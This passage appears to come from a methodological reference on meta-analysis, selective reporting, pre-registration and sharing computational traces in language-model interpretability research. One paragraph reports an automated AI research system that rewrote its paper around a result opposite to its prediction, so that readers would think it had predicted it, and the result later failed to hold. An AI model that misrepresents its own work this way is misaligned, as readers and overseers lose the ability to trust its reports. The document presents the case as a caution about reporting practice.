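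For studies of model internals, Graichen and colleagues counted papers instead. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information. Of 140 mechanistic papers, 79 per cent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. They conclude that language models encode a substantial amount of syntax, but that researchers still know little about the mechanisms that use it.

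This method is called vote counting, because each paper gets one vote regardless of its size, precision or result. It loses information, as the syntheses of explained advice show. Haag's 2024 and 2026 versions have the same estimate, 0.09, but a vote count based on significance would record no effect for the first and a positive effect for the second. Of the 11 comparisons with advice alone in Schemmer and colleagues' data, six are positive and five negative, and the only two with intervals that exclude zero point in opposite directions. A vote count would produce a tie. The pooled interval, from −0.15 to 0.30, shows that a large average benefit is unlikely but a modest one is still possible.

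Adding studies does not necessarily make a count of significant results more accurate. Suppose an explanation has a true effect of 0.3, and every experiment has 50 people in each group. Only about a third of the experiments will find a significant effect, so most will count against it however many times researchers repeat the experiment. Pooling ten of them reduces the standard error from 0.20 to 0.06, which makes the effect clear.

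In probing research, vote counting is more likely to overstate an effect than to understate it. A probe that barely beats its control score counts the same as one that recovers nearly everything. Even a network with random weights, like the BERT that Méloux and colleagues probed, can produce a result that counts as positive unless the study compares its probe with a suitable baseline.

The count may also be too coarse to detect real differences. Graichen and colleagues found no substantial difference in probing success between types of syntax, even though the behavioural scores differed clearly. They take this as further evidence that successful probing does not show how well a model uses the information. They may be right, but the count could also have hidden a difference, because strong and weak results look alike if nearly every study counts as a success.

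The votes are also not independent. Many papers studied the same few models, so fifty positive papers on BERT would all be votes about one model. The sets of papers behind the 85 and 79 per cent figures also overlap, because some mechanistic papers used probes. Both figures depend on how researchers interpreted their own results, and Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that positive findings are more likely to be published.

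They had hoped to do more with the mechanistic papers, but after dividing the papers by method and type of syntax, they found the groups too small and too varied to synthesise. With 11 types of syntax and more than 80 techniques, there are at least 880 possible combinations for 140 papers. The pooled contrasts in *Steering Under Compression* avoided this problem because one team measured three models in the same way, but this also means the contrasts cannot be used to compare laboratories.

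A meta-analyst could use the public database to study a narrower question, such as how much patching a given type of component changes subject–verb agreement, but would need an effect size and standard error from every paper. Graichen and colleagues found that many papers give incomplete information about their models and methods, and only 11 of the 25 papers with BLiMP scores reported them by category.

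## Selective reporting and pre-registration

A meta-analysis can combine only the results that researchers report. If they tried many layers, prompts and metrics and reported only the best result, the pooled effect will be too large, and a random-effects model will not correct it.

### How choosing after the results inflates an effect

Suppose that none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small affects a certain behaviour, and a researcher tests each one at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

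1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴ = 0.9994

and the expected number of false positives is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. Real tests of attention heads are not independent, because they use the same prompts and the heads feed into one another. If all 144 tests always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would be only 5 per cent, but the expected number would still be 7.2. Testing each head at a level of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, keeps the chance of any false positive to 5 per cent at most, whether or not the tests are independent.

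The search also inflates the estimated effect size. If every true effect is zero and each head's estimate has a standard error of 0.05 logits, the largest of 144 independent estimates will be about 0.13 on average. An ordinary 95 per cent interval around 0.13 excludes zero, so the head with the largest estimate would appear to have a real effect.

A researcher who tries ten layers, eight strengths, three sets of prompts and two metrics in a steering study has 480 results to choose from. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. In two small language models, other combinations changed the label. One feature's apparent peak in effectiveness at moderate strengths came entirely from the output breaking down.

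A statistical correction requires a full count of the tests that were run. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports 153 tests and corrects for the 95 it treats as confirmatory. Another remedy is to select components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. In the example of the 144 heads, new measurements of the winning head would average zero. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) selected attention heads in Gemma-2 2B using 20 cases in which a suggested answer had changed the model's response, then validated them on 20 others.

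Researchers can also change the hypothesis to fit the results. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system that did this while studying absorption, a defect of sparse autoencoders in which a general feature fails to respond to some inputs because a more specific feature responds instead. The system had predicted that features with high absorption would be harder to steer with. It found the opposite (r = 0.35, p = 0.0003) and rewrote its paper around "Absorption as Steering Signature". A later comparison with matched features found no significant effect (p = 0.299). Someone who read only the rewritten paper would have thought the system had predicted the first result.

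### What tests for publication bias can detect

Some studies are never published. If the true effect is zero and only significant positive results are published, the published estimates will average about 2.3 standard errors above zero. That is 0.47 for studies with a standard error of 0.20 and 0.12 for studies with a standard error of 0.05.

A funnel plot can reveal selective reporting. It shows each study's effect against its standard error. If results are reported regardless of outcome, small studies scatter widely around the average and large ones scatter narrowly, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. Selective reporting leaves one side of the funnel's wide end empty.

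Small-study tests, such as Egger's test, replace the visual judgment with a regression that gives more weight to the more precise studies:

effect = β₀ + β₁ × SE + error

If effects have nothing to do with precision, β₁ is zero. In the example above it would be about 2.3.

A selection model estimates how likely a result is to be published. In a simple version, significant results always appear and other results appear with probability *w*. The analyst estimates *w* together with the average effect and τ². Suppose the model implies that half of all results should be non-significant, but the synthesis contains 18 significant results and two non-significant ones. The estimate of *w* is 2/18, or 11 per cent, and the model lowers its estimate of the average effect to allow for the missing studies.

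These methods have very little power when there are few studies. Egger's regression estimates two coefficients, so three studies leave one degree of freedom, and the slope would have to be 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A common rule of thumb is to use the test only with at least ten studies, and even then it often misses moderate bias. A selection model has to estimate at least three quantities, and if every published result is significant, the data contain almost no information about *w*.

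A funnel plot can also be asymmetrical without selective publication, for example if researchers use fewer prompts on small models and the effect really is larger in those models. If nearly every paper uses a few hundred prompts, the standard errors will be too similar to form a funnel.

Some kinds of selective reporting leave a funnel plot symmetrical. Picking the largest of many noisy estimates inflates a result by some number of standard errors, so it inflates small studies more and makes the plot asymmetrical. But if all researchers pick the metric or the kind of prompt on which the effect really is largest, large studies are inflated as much as small ones. No test on the published numbers can detect this, so readers can learn about it only from a record of what the researchers planned.

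### What a registration would fix

*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes the usual procedure for preregistration. Researchers enter their plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date. They can keep the entry private until the study is finished, and they may depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why. Work that only looks for patterns needs no registration, but researchers should label it exploratory.

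A registered report goes further, because a journal reviews the plan before there are any results and promises to publish the study if the researchers carry it out as agreed. Negative results then have the same chance of publication as positive ones, and reviewers can correct the design before the researchers run the experiment. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in natural language processing (NLP) that offered this.

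Their question lists for NLP studies cover hypotheses, variables, data splits, parameter settings and analysis. An interpretability study also has to specify an intervention and a baseline. A registration for a patching study might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The attention head with the largest effect on one set of prompts also matters on new prompts |
| Models | Six named checkpoints, two of which stay unused until the final test |
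| Data split | 500 prompts for choosing the head; 500 with new names and sentence templates for testing it |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output at the last token with its value on a prompt with a random name |
| Baseline | The same replacement in 100 random heads from the same layers |
| Primary metric | Average drop in logit difference, minus the average drop for the random heads |
| Exclusions | Models that complete fewer than 80 per cent of the prompts correctly |
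| Smallest effect of interest | 0.5 logits |
| Decision rule | Supported if the whole 90 per cent interval for the average across models is above 0.5; rejected if it is all below 0.5; otherwise inconclusive |

A pre-registration plan can specify a rule for choosing the attention head without naming the head. If the plan also states the smallest effect of interest, a tiny but statistically significant effect does not count as support, and a precise result near zero can count as evidence against the claim.

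In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) allowed for a fourth verdict, Undefined, for comparisons that proved impossible to make. The study measured holonomy, roughly how much a small region of activation space twists, in planes built from pairs of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B. Richards predicted more holonomy where both features were active than where only one was. The prediction failed, and the effect ran in the opposite direction, with a contrast of −0.29 on a logarithmic scale (95 per cent interval −0.44 to −0.15). Richards left a second prediction, which also involved random planes, undefined because too few planes of the three types matched in size.

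### The dated ledger of the quantized-steering study

Bhandari and Wade's *Steering Under Compression*, the source of the pooled contrasts for 8-bit and 4-bit models, has an unusually full record of how a plan changed. These are the main steps, all in 2026:

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | First freeze, with four models and four behaviours, or 16 combinations to pool |
| 29 June | Second freeze after a power analysis; output length added; margin of 0.03 and three-label rule fixed |
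| 3 July | Refusal dropped as a behaviour, which reduces the planned pool to 12 |
| 10–11 July | Multiple-choice capability test replaced with school mathematics problems |
| 12 July | Method for combining the five runs fixed |
| 14 July | First look at the combined results |
| 15–16 July | Correction to the program that reads the model's answers |
| 3 August | New rule for output length, after the registered one failed |
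| 14 August | All 45 sentiment runs rescored with the corrected program |

The power analysis showed that no single combination of model and behaviour could establish equivalence. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 85 per cent, one accuracy score has a standard error of 0.025. The contrast involves four such scores, so its standard error would be about 0.05 if their errors were independent. The 90 per cent interval would then extend 0.08 on either side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a margin of ±0.03 even if the true difference were zero. Bhandari and Wade therefore made the pooled result their main test.

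The original capability test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question in a single step, and the researchers steered only the last token, so each answer received only one small intervention. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. When they steered every token as a check, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. Without that check, a paper could have presented the flat scores as proof that steering does not reduce capability.

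*Patching the Protocol* (2026), a taxonomy of changes to registered plans, separates changes made before the data from those made after. By that standard, the correction to the answer-reading program needs the most scrutiny, because it came a day after the first look at the results. The old program missed some answers that ended in a bare number. The correction rescored 1,644 answers from wrong to right and readmitted a Llama run that had failed the selection rule. It seems justified, since Bhandari and Wade reviewed every changed answer and applied the same correction to all 45 runs. But the paper does not report the pooled contrasts under the old scoring, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the correction changed a label.

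The rule for output length failed because it counted collapsed output as the maximum effect. Of the five full-precision runs for each model, none passed for Qwen or Llama, one passed for Mistral and two passed for Gemma. The new rule excludes any strength at which more than 10 per cent of outputs fail, and three to five runs per model passed it. Bhandari and Wade chose that threshold after seeing the failures, so they also report thresholds of 5 and 25 per cent and claim no confirmatory result for length. Without pre-registration, they could have presented the new rule as their original method.

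The sentiment pool includes only three of the 12 planned combinations. Because the target of 12 is on record, readers know that "Equivalent" for the 8-bit models is an interim result. They also know that a June pilot suggested compressed models need steering multipliers 1.1 to 1.2 times as large. In the main runs, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.12, with no consistent direction.

The record still has gaps. Bhandari and Wade give no reason for dropping refusal. The first freeze also included activation quantization, which stores the activations as well as the weights at lower precision, and they did not record when or why they dropped it.

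### Trials in machine learning

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the main archive of NLP research that mentioned pre-registration. A NeurIPS workshop held in 2020 and again in 2021 tried registered reports, in which reviewers assess experimental protocols before there are results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposed a lighter template, in which researchers fix the data, metrics and baselines before using the test set. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) observed that the 2021 workshop and an earlier one at a computer vision conference had not visibly changed practice.

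Several interpretability studies from 2026 registered predictions, mostly by storing a dated plan in their own code repository. In the largest example, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the layers at which five language models commit to a wrong plus or minus sign in mathematics, and tested whether steering there would correct it. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and set numerical pass marks, and kept 2,253 new cases for the final tests. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed, including one they added after freezing the plan and labelled exploratory.

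They predicted that steering would fail for Phi-4, with at most 10 per cent of errors changing sign. Six of the 145 errors (about 4 per cent) changed sign. Had they not registered this prediction, it could easily have looked like an excuse for a failed experiment.

The result for Gemma-3 27B shows both the value of a frozen plan and how hard it can be to follow one. According to the pre-registration appendix, the frozen choice was layers 55 and 58, but the new cases later pointed to layers 58 and 60. Agarwal and colleagues say they kept the original layers for scoring, and four of Gemma's five scored predictions narrowly missed. The choice of layer matters a great deal, since removing the sign direction at layer 60 weakened the model's preference for the wrong sign by 0.56 logits, compared with 0.15 at layer 58.

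However, another appendix gives layers 58 and 60 as the frozen pair. The one successful prediction for Gemma, that steering would correct at least 5 per cent of errors, depends on 18 corrected cases, the same total reported elsewhere for steering at layers 58 and 60, so that test seems to have used the later pair. Readers can check this against the dated files, which they could not do for an unregistered study.

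A meta-analyst should use the measured effects at the frozen layers, not the number of passes, because the pass marks differed between models and Agarwal and colleagues set the later ones with the earlier results in mind.

Other studies also published their failures. *HiPACE* (2026) tested a proxy for absorption in sparse autoencoders. The proxy needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower to pass, but the reported correlation was +0.41. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of model merging, seven of 14 predictions held, four failed and three had mixed results. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) registered four of its five experiments and explains how each deviation from the registered plan affects the interpretation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every failed prediction, although ten of its frozen files are not yet public.

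A plan in a private repository is weaker evidence than an entry in an external registry. The plan for *Before the Word* (2026) was an internal document with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash proves when the file existed only if someone else recorded it at the time. Dates in a code repository are also reliable only if nobody has rewritten its history, as Lu (2026) acknowledges in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*.

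Lu used an AI agent to test whether ideas from solid-state physics could predict structure in language models, and kept a permanent catalogue of every attempt. Seventeen of the 18 completed studies were negative. One registered check had passed with a correlation of 0.52 between two measurements of attention heads and neurons. Lu later found that an average of 84 per cent of the text positions used for one measurement were padding, a bug that fixing the test in advance could not prevent. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.05.

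### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists adopted pre-registration after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In a 2015 project, only 39 of 100 published effects replicated, and the average effect was about half its original size. Protzko and colleagues (2023) then seemed to show that better methods solve the problem. They replicated 16 recent findings from studies that combined pre-registration with large samples, confirmatory tests and open methods. According to Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024), the replicated effects averaged 97 per cent of their original size, and 86 per cent of the replications were significant in the expected direction.

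Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that Protzko and colleagues had not pre-registered their central claim, that these practices improve replicability. They also preferred a stricter measure of success, which lowered the replication rate to 71 per cent. The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, investigated and retracted the paper in September 2024, partly because the analyses behind the main claim were not pre-registered, although the paper said they were. The design also could not isolate the effect of pre-registration, because all 16 studies used all four practices.

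Transparent Replications' *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* reports that findings completely or mostly replicated in 10 of the project's first 12 replications of randomly selected recent papers from leading journals. Seven of the 12 original studies were pre-registered, but only two followed their pre-registration without undisclosed changes, and two departed from theirs in major ways. The sample is too small to show whether pre-registered studies replicate better, but it does show that pre-registration helps only if someone compares the registration with the paper, which the journal *Psychological Science* now does before publication.

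The case for pre-registration in interpretability research therefore depends less on proof that it raises replication rates than on what it lets readers check.

### Objections and replies

Søgaard and colleagues present the debate over pre-registration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One objection is that much research on language models starts with curiosity and no hypothesis. Their example is a study of a multilingual model that found, among other things, that knowledge transfers best between languages with similar grammar. Nobody could have listed all its findings in advance, and interpretability research is at least as exploratory.

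Van Miltenburg and colleagues would leave exploratory work unregistered and register a follow-up test of what it finds. The sign-error study did both in one paper. This proposal is less convincing if reviewers come to treat registration as a sign of quality, because researchers might then choose safe questions. Søgaard and colleagues also suggest letting researchers reclassify a registered study as exploratory when the results lead them in a different direction.

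Peeking is harder to prevent in interpretability research than in drug trials. A drug company can't see the outcome of a trial before it treats patients, but anyone can run an open model on a public dataset, look at the result and then register the "prediction". Even an honest researcher may test after each batch of prompts and stop when the result is significant. Testing at five equally spaced points, each time at the 5 per cent level, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 per cent.

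Testing on new prompts and new models offers some protection against selective reporting. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend confirming a finding on a newly collected test set. An interpretability team could register the program that generates its prompts, then seed it with a random number that a public source announces later. A model released after registration is better still, since nobody outside the developer could have examined it beforehand. Testing on held-out models also helps show whether the finding generalises.

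Researchers who check their results repeatedly can use anytime-valid intervals, which keep their stated error rate regardless of the number of checks but are wider than ordinary intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies these intervals to causal claims about networks. The intervals do not correct for switching to a different metric or layer unless the researcher includes those choices in the procedure.

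Søgaard and colleagues also doubt that registration would make negative results more useful. They argue that one success is enough to show that a method works, whereas showing that it doesn't work would require testing it in every setting. This is a fair point about a single study, but a null result with a narrow interval is useful to a meta-analysis even if it settles nothing alone. If such results are missing, the average and τ² will both be wrong.

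They conclude that NLP researchers should register only work where errors could do serious harm, such as medical or legal applications, because other mistakes do little damage and researchers soon correct them. In interpretability, this rule would cover claims that developers might use to decide whether a model is safe to release. It would leave out most of the small studies needed for a synthesis, so a short private registration for those seems better than none.

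A plan may also become outdated if new models are released before the study is finished. This is a serious problem for registered reports, because review can take months, and by the time an experiment is approved, few people could still be using the models it tests. Ordinary registration is much faster. Agarwal and colleagues froze their plan for Mistral on 14 September and ran the final tests on 19 September. A plan can also set a rule for choosing models, such as the newest open model of a given size from each of five developers on a fixed date. If a better model appears later, the team can add it under a dated amendment and report the original models separately.

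## Sharing computational traces

Pre-registration lets readers compare a study with its plan, but they can't re-analyse the results without the underlying data. In interpretability research, those data are computational traces, the recorded activations and outputs of a network on given inputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers can ask only a limited number of questions about a network and must answer each one from a limited number of traces. A meta-analyst needs to know which question the traces were used to answer and how many traces there are.

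### What a trace has to include

To make a trace usable by others, researchers need to record:

- the exact version of the model
- the tokens it received, including any padding or start marker
- the activations, with their layer and position
- the intervention, if there was one
- the output
- the numerical precision
- the code and the versions of the software libraries

Leaving out one detail can force other researchers to guess it. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, filtered out unusually large activations but did not publish the exact threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore had to test the autoencoders with three thresholds: 5, 10 and 20 times the median size.

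Numerical precision matters when effects are small. Many models are run in bfloat16, a two-byte format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If two logits are both about 20, rounding can change their difference by up to 0.125. An effect of 0.1 logits on a single prompt could therefore be a rounding error.

### Three levels of detail

Researchers can share traces at different levels of detail:

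| What they share | Example | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | The activations at every layer for every token | Train new probes and sparse autoencoders |
| Per-prompt effects | The logit difference for each prompt, before and after patching each head | Recalculate averages and standard errors, test moderators, include weak effects |
| Summaries | A circuit diagram or a list of important heads | Count how often a head appears |

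Raw activations are the most detailed traces, but they can't replace per-prompt effects. Activations from an ordinary run don't show what the output would have been after a patch, so someone has to run the model again to find out.

Per-prompt effects are the most useful level of detail for a meta-analysis. Suppose a paper reports an average effect of 0.60 on 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is 0.021. But if the researchers wrote 20 prompts from each of ten templates, and effects within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.069. Per-prompt effects and template labels, which a published circuit diagram doesn't include, let an analyst estimate that correlation and correct the standard error. The analyst can also check whether the effect differs between types of prompt, such as active and passive sentences.

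The file should contain the logit differences from the clean, corrupted and patched runs so that the analyst can average the numerator and denominator of a normalised effect separately. If a patch restores 3 logits of a 6-logit gap on each of two prompts and all of a 0.2-logit gap on a third, the average of the three ratios is 0.67, but dividing the totals gives 0.51.

### What storage costs

Most current language models have a residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. At two bytes a value, saving it after every layer takes

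bytes per token = layers × width × 2

Storing one activation vector per layer, at two bytes per value, takes about 18 KB per token for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. For a network with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it takes about 1.3 MB per token, so a million tokens would take about 1.3 TB.

Patching multiplies the cost because each patch requires another run. The table shows the storage needed for 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each, assuming that the larger network has 64 attention heads in each layer and that each effect takes four bytes:

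| What researchers save | GPT-2 small | 80-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, clean runs only | 0.37 GB | 26 GB |
| Residual stream, one run for every patched head | 53 GB | 134 TB |
| One effect for each prompt and head | 0.6 MB | 20 MB |

Per-prompt effects are small enough to share alongside a paper's code, but complete activations from every patched run of a large model are not. Saving the full output can also take a lot of space. GPT-2 gives a score to each of 50,257 possible tokens, and these scores take up about 100 KB per input token, over five times as much as the residual stream.

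The largest collections of activations come from training sparse autoencoders. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 TB) of activations from Google's Gemma 2 models, using four bytes per value. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. If storage costs rise in proportion to time, they would take at least 100 to 1,000 days to match the cost of regenerating the activations. Storage is clearly worthwhile for a team that reuses the data every week, but it may not be for an archive opened once in five years.

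### Why not recompute everything?

If the weights and prompts are public, there is little reason to share raw activations from a small model, because anyone can generate them again. A single graphics card can run GPT-2 small on 1,000 short prompts in seconds, possibly faster than someone could download the activations.

The argument is weaker for the results of interventions. Computing exact scores for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes tens of millions of runs, but the scores fill only 130 MB. It makes little sense for every meta-analyst to repeat that work.

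Large models are also hard to run. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024) note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over several machines. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those since February 2023 studied models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, although much better open models were available. They suggest that engineering barriers are part of the reason. If few groups can run a large model, even fewer will run one to check someone else's result.

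Software also changes. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) is unusually careful in listing the exact versions of Python and four libraries. It gives version 6.24.6 of the SAE Lens library for its reference environment and 6.51.1 for training some of the comparison models, so a single version number for the whole paper would have been wrong. Different libraries can also produce different activations from the same model. For example, TransformerLens converts a model's weights to a standard format when it loads them, which can change the internal values even if the output stays the same.

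Exact recomputation is sometimes impossible. Gemma Scope's training jobs ran at different speeds, so they did not all use the same data or the same order. Rerunning the code would produce different autoencoders, so the released weights are the only exact record of the originals. Outside researchers cannot run closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude on their own machines, and researchers may lose access to a version once its developer retires it. Developers who refuse to release weights or activations might still agree to release per-prompt effects, which reveal far less about the model.

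Recomputing also can't recover the history of a study. Anyone with the weights can patch the heads a paper left out, but they can't find out how many sets of prompts the researchers tried first. Shared traces show this only if they include the abandoned attempts.

Open weights are still valuable because they let readers check shared traces by rerunning only a sample of the prompts. If 5 per cent of the entries in a file are wrong, a reader who reruns 50 prompts chosen at random has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

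### Peak coordinates and whole brain maps

Brain imaging offers evidence on what researchers lose when they share only summaries. A typical study produces a three-dimensional map with a statistic for each of thousands of small cubes, called voxels. Papers traditionally report only the coordinates of the highest peaks. Neurosynth, a database that extracts these coordinates automatically, had collected more than 300,000 of them from nearly 10,000 papers by 2015.

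NeuroVault stores whole maps instead. Pooling them amounts to running a separate meta-analysis in every voxel, as *Meta-analytic methods for neuroimaging data explained* puts it, and can detect weak effects that no single study would report. In *NeuroVault.org*, the paper that introduced the repository, Gorgolewski, Varoquaux and colleagues (2015) compare leaving out such effects to not publishing null results.

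The same problem arises with lists of attention heads. Suppose ten studies patch the same head in GPT-2 small on different prompts. The true effect is 0.10 logits, and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.08. Each study lists only heads with an estimated effect above 0.16. About two of the ten will list the head, with an average estimate of 0.21, about twice the true value. Pooling all ten estimates gives an average close to 0.10, with a standard error of 0.025.

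To show what whole maps can do, Gorgolewski and colleagues searched NeuroVault for studies of people stopping an action they had already prepared. They pooled the eight suitable maps they found, which came from four studies with 67 participants. The result closely resembled Neurosynth's map, which was built from the coordinates reported in 151 studies. It also showed reduced activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which was missing from the coordinate-based map, probably because most papers list only increases. A circuit diagram that includes only helpful components would similarly omit attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

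This was a demonstration by the people who built NeuroVault, and they judged the similarity by eye. They pooled standardised test statistics, which depend on sample size as well as effect size, and their method does not estimate heterogeneity. They cite a 2009 comparison in which the two approaches overlapped only modestly and coordinates had less power to detect effects. *The Influence of Study-Level Inference Models and Study Set Size* also reports "a clear loss of information" from using only peaks. In its tests, which all used one dataset, coordinate-based methods needed at least 20 or 35 studies to be reliable. A method that used each peak's size as well as its location gave the best results. So an interpretability paper that can share only a list of heads should at least give each head's effect and standard error.

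Imaging researchers can pool whole-brain maps because they align every brain to a standard template, so a voxel has roughly the same location in every map. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can pool complete sets of attention-head effects this way only when several teams study the same model. For separately trained networks, they first have to match the heads by function.

NeuroVault's early data also show the danger of asking uploaders for too little description. The site made most descriptive fields optional to keep uploading quick. Before their analysis, Gorgolewski and colleagues removed 14 of 692 images as outliers, including cropped images and brain atlases labelled as statistical maps. They warn that voluntary deposits may not represent the field, although they expect studies with shared maps to be more trustworthy than average.

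### Minimum reporting in genomics

Journals made data sharing compulsory in genomics. In the 1990s and 2000s, many biologists used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The results depend heavily on how the laboratory prepared the samples and processed the data. In 2001, a society of microarray researchers published MIAME, a standard for the minimum information authors should provide. According to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, the Nature journals adopted it in 2002 and required authors to deposit their data in a public repository before submitting a paper.

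The standard spread quickly. Brazma (2009), in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, reports that most scientific journals required it and that researchers had copied it for many other technologies. By 2010, the largest repository held more than 17,000 experiments, according to *Assessing the quality of annotations in asthma gene expression experiments*.

However, many of the deposits were hard to reuse. *MiMiR*, a 2008 paper, reports that repositories often did not enforce the standard and that most public datasets lacked the experimental details needed for a new analysis. Its developers were presenting a rival platform, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but the 2010 paper also found problems with the annotations. Checking that a dataset is complete is harder for a journal than checking that it exists, because it requires either software that rejects missing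 fields or someone who knows the experiment.

Convenience matters too. *A simple spreadsheet-based, MIAME-supportive format for microarray data* proposed MAGE-TAB, a format that let biologists describe an experiment in ordinary spreadsheets, one of which links each sample to its data files.

Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent for guidelines in mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists because their experiments run entirely in software, which can record most of the necessary details automatically.

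### What current tools store

The NNsight software library already records some of this information. It turns an experiment into an intervention graph, a file that lists which activations to read, what to change and what to save. Researchers can share the file, keep successive versions of it, and run it on their own computers or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded for many users at once. In 2024 tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, activation patching on models with 3 billion parameters or more ran faster on NDIF than on a dedicated high-performance computing node.

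In a patching experiment, NDIF can calculate the logit differences on its own machines and return only those, so researchers don't have to download huge activation files. These values are close to what a meta-analysis needs, but they go to the researcher who requested them, and the 2024 design does not include a public archive of results. Someone who finds an intervention graph years later can rerun it only if they can still get the weights and compatible software.

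Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of sparse autoencoders, keeps a public archive that in 2026 holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. Its page for one Llama 3.1 8B feature gives the layer, a label ("terms related to press releases and announcements"), the model that generated the label, and the number and length of the prompts. The site also saves the results of searches and steering experiments, which users can share by link. Its exports are public, and researchers can host their own copy with their own models and data. In August 2026 it introduced interp-engine, which it describes as a standardised engine for interpretability work.

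Google's two Gemma Scope releases provide tools for new experiments. The first contains more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders, counting versions with different levels of sparsity, and remains available, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a successor that covers all sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and required storing about 110 petabytes of data. The public release, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), consists of weights, evaluations and software.

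The new release includes some autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, so researchers can check whether a feature recurs across seeds without training their own autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality, which limits what a meta-analysis of their evaluations could establish.

These tools don't yet supply the basic unit of a meta-analysis, which is a study with a stated estimand, an effect for each prompt and enough information to calculate a standard error. An NNsight file specifies the computation but need not include the claim it tests. Neuronpedia organises its data mainly by model and feature, and Gemma Scope by model, layer and type of autoencoder. None of them has a search like NeuroVault's that would let an analyst enter "indirect object identification" and download comparable patching effects from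 every team that has studied it.

### A minimal record for one patching study

The following record is this reference's own suggestion, not an existing standard. It has two files. The first describes the study:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Some heads in GPT-2 small copy the indirect object's name to the output |
| Estimand | Average denoising effect of each head's output at the last token, measured as a logit difference |
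| Model | Name, version and hash of the weights file |
| Corrupted prompt | Same sentence with a random name in place of the indirect object |
| Precision | 32-bit for the model and the saved values |
| Software | Version of every library, code version and random seed |
| Coverage | All 144 heads, including those with no effect |
| Abandoned analyses | Two other sets of prompts, with their results attached |
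| Exclusions | None; the second file marks wrong answers |

The second file has one row for each prompt and head:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Prompt and template labels | Standard errors that allow for similar prompts |
| Tokens of both prompts and both answers | Exact reruns and new moderators |
| Logits of both answers in the clean, corrupted and patched runs | Raw and normalised effects |
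| Log of the summed exponentials of all logits, for each run | Conversion to probabilities |
| Whether the prompt helped choose the heads | Unbiased estimates from the remaining prompts |

The fourth field is there because papers disagree about whether to measure logits or probabilities. The conversion is

log probability of an answer = its logit − log Σ exp(all logits)

Saving one extra number per run therefore lets an analyst use either scale without storing the whole output.

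For 1,000 prompts and 144 heads, the values from the patched runs take less than 2 MB. The clean and corrupted values are the same for every head, so researchers can store them once per prompt. They should also include the residual stream for about ten prompts, so anyone rerunning the experiment can check that their software produces the same activations. At 20 tokens per prompt, this adds about 4 MB for GPT-2 small and 260 MB for the 80-layer network.

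If the prompts contain private conversations, researchers could replace the text and tokens with the moderators they think others will need, such as length, language and topic. Others could still recalculate the standard errors but could not rerun the experiment or test a moderator the researchers had not recorded.

Patching software could fill in most of the fields and block export until every field is complete. Researchers would still have to enter the claim, the template labels and the analyses they abandoned.

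## Replicating interpretability findings and what reform would require

A shared trace lets other researchers recalculate a result, but it can't show whether the result would turn up again. To find that out, someone has to repeat the experiment, and the meaning of a failure depends on what they changed:

| Test | What changes | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Nothing | Missing files, changed software, or a paper that misdescribes its own code |
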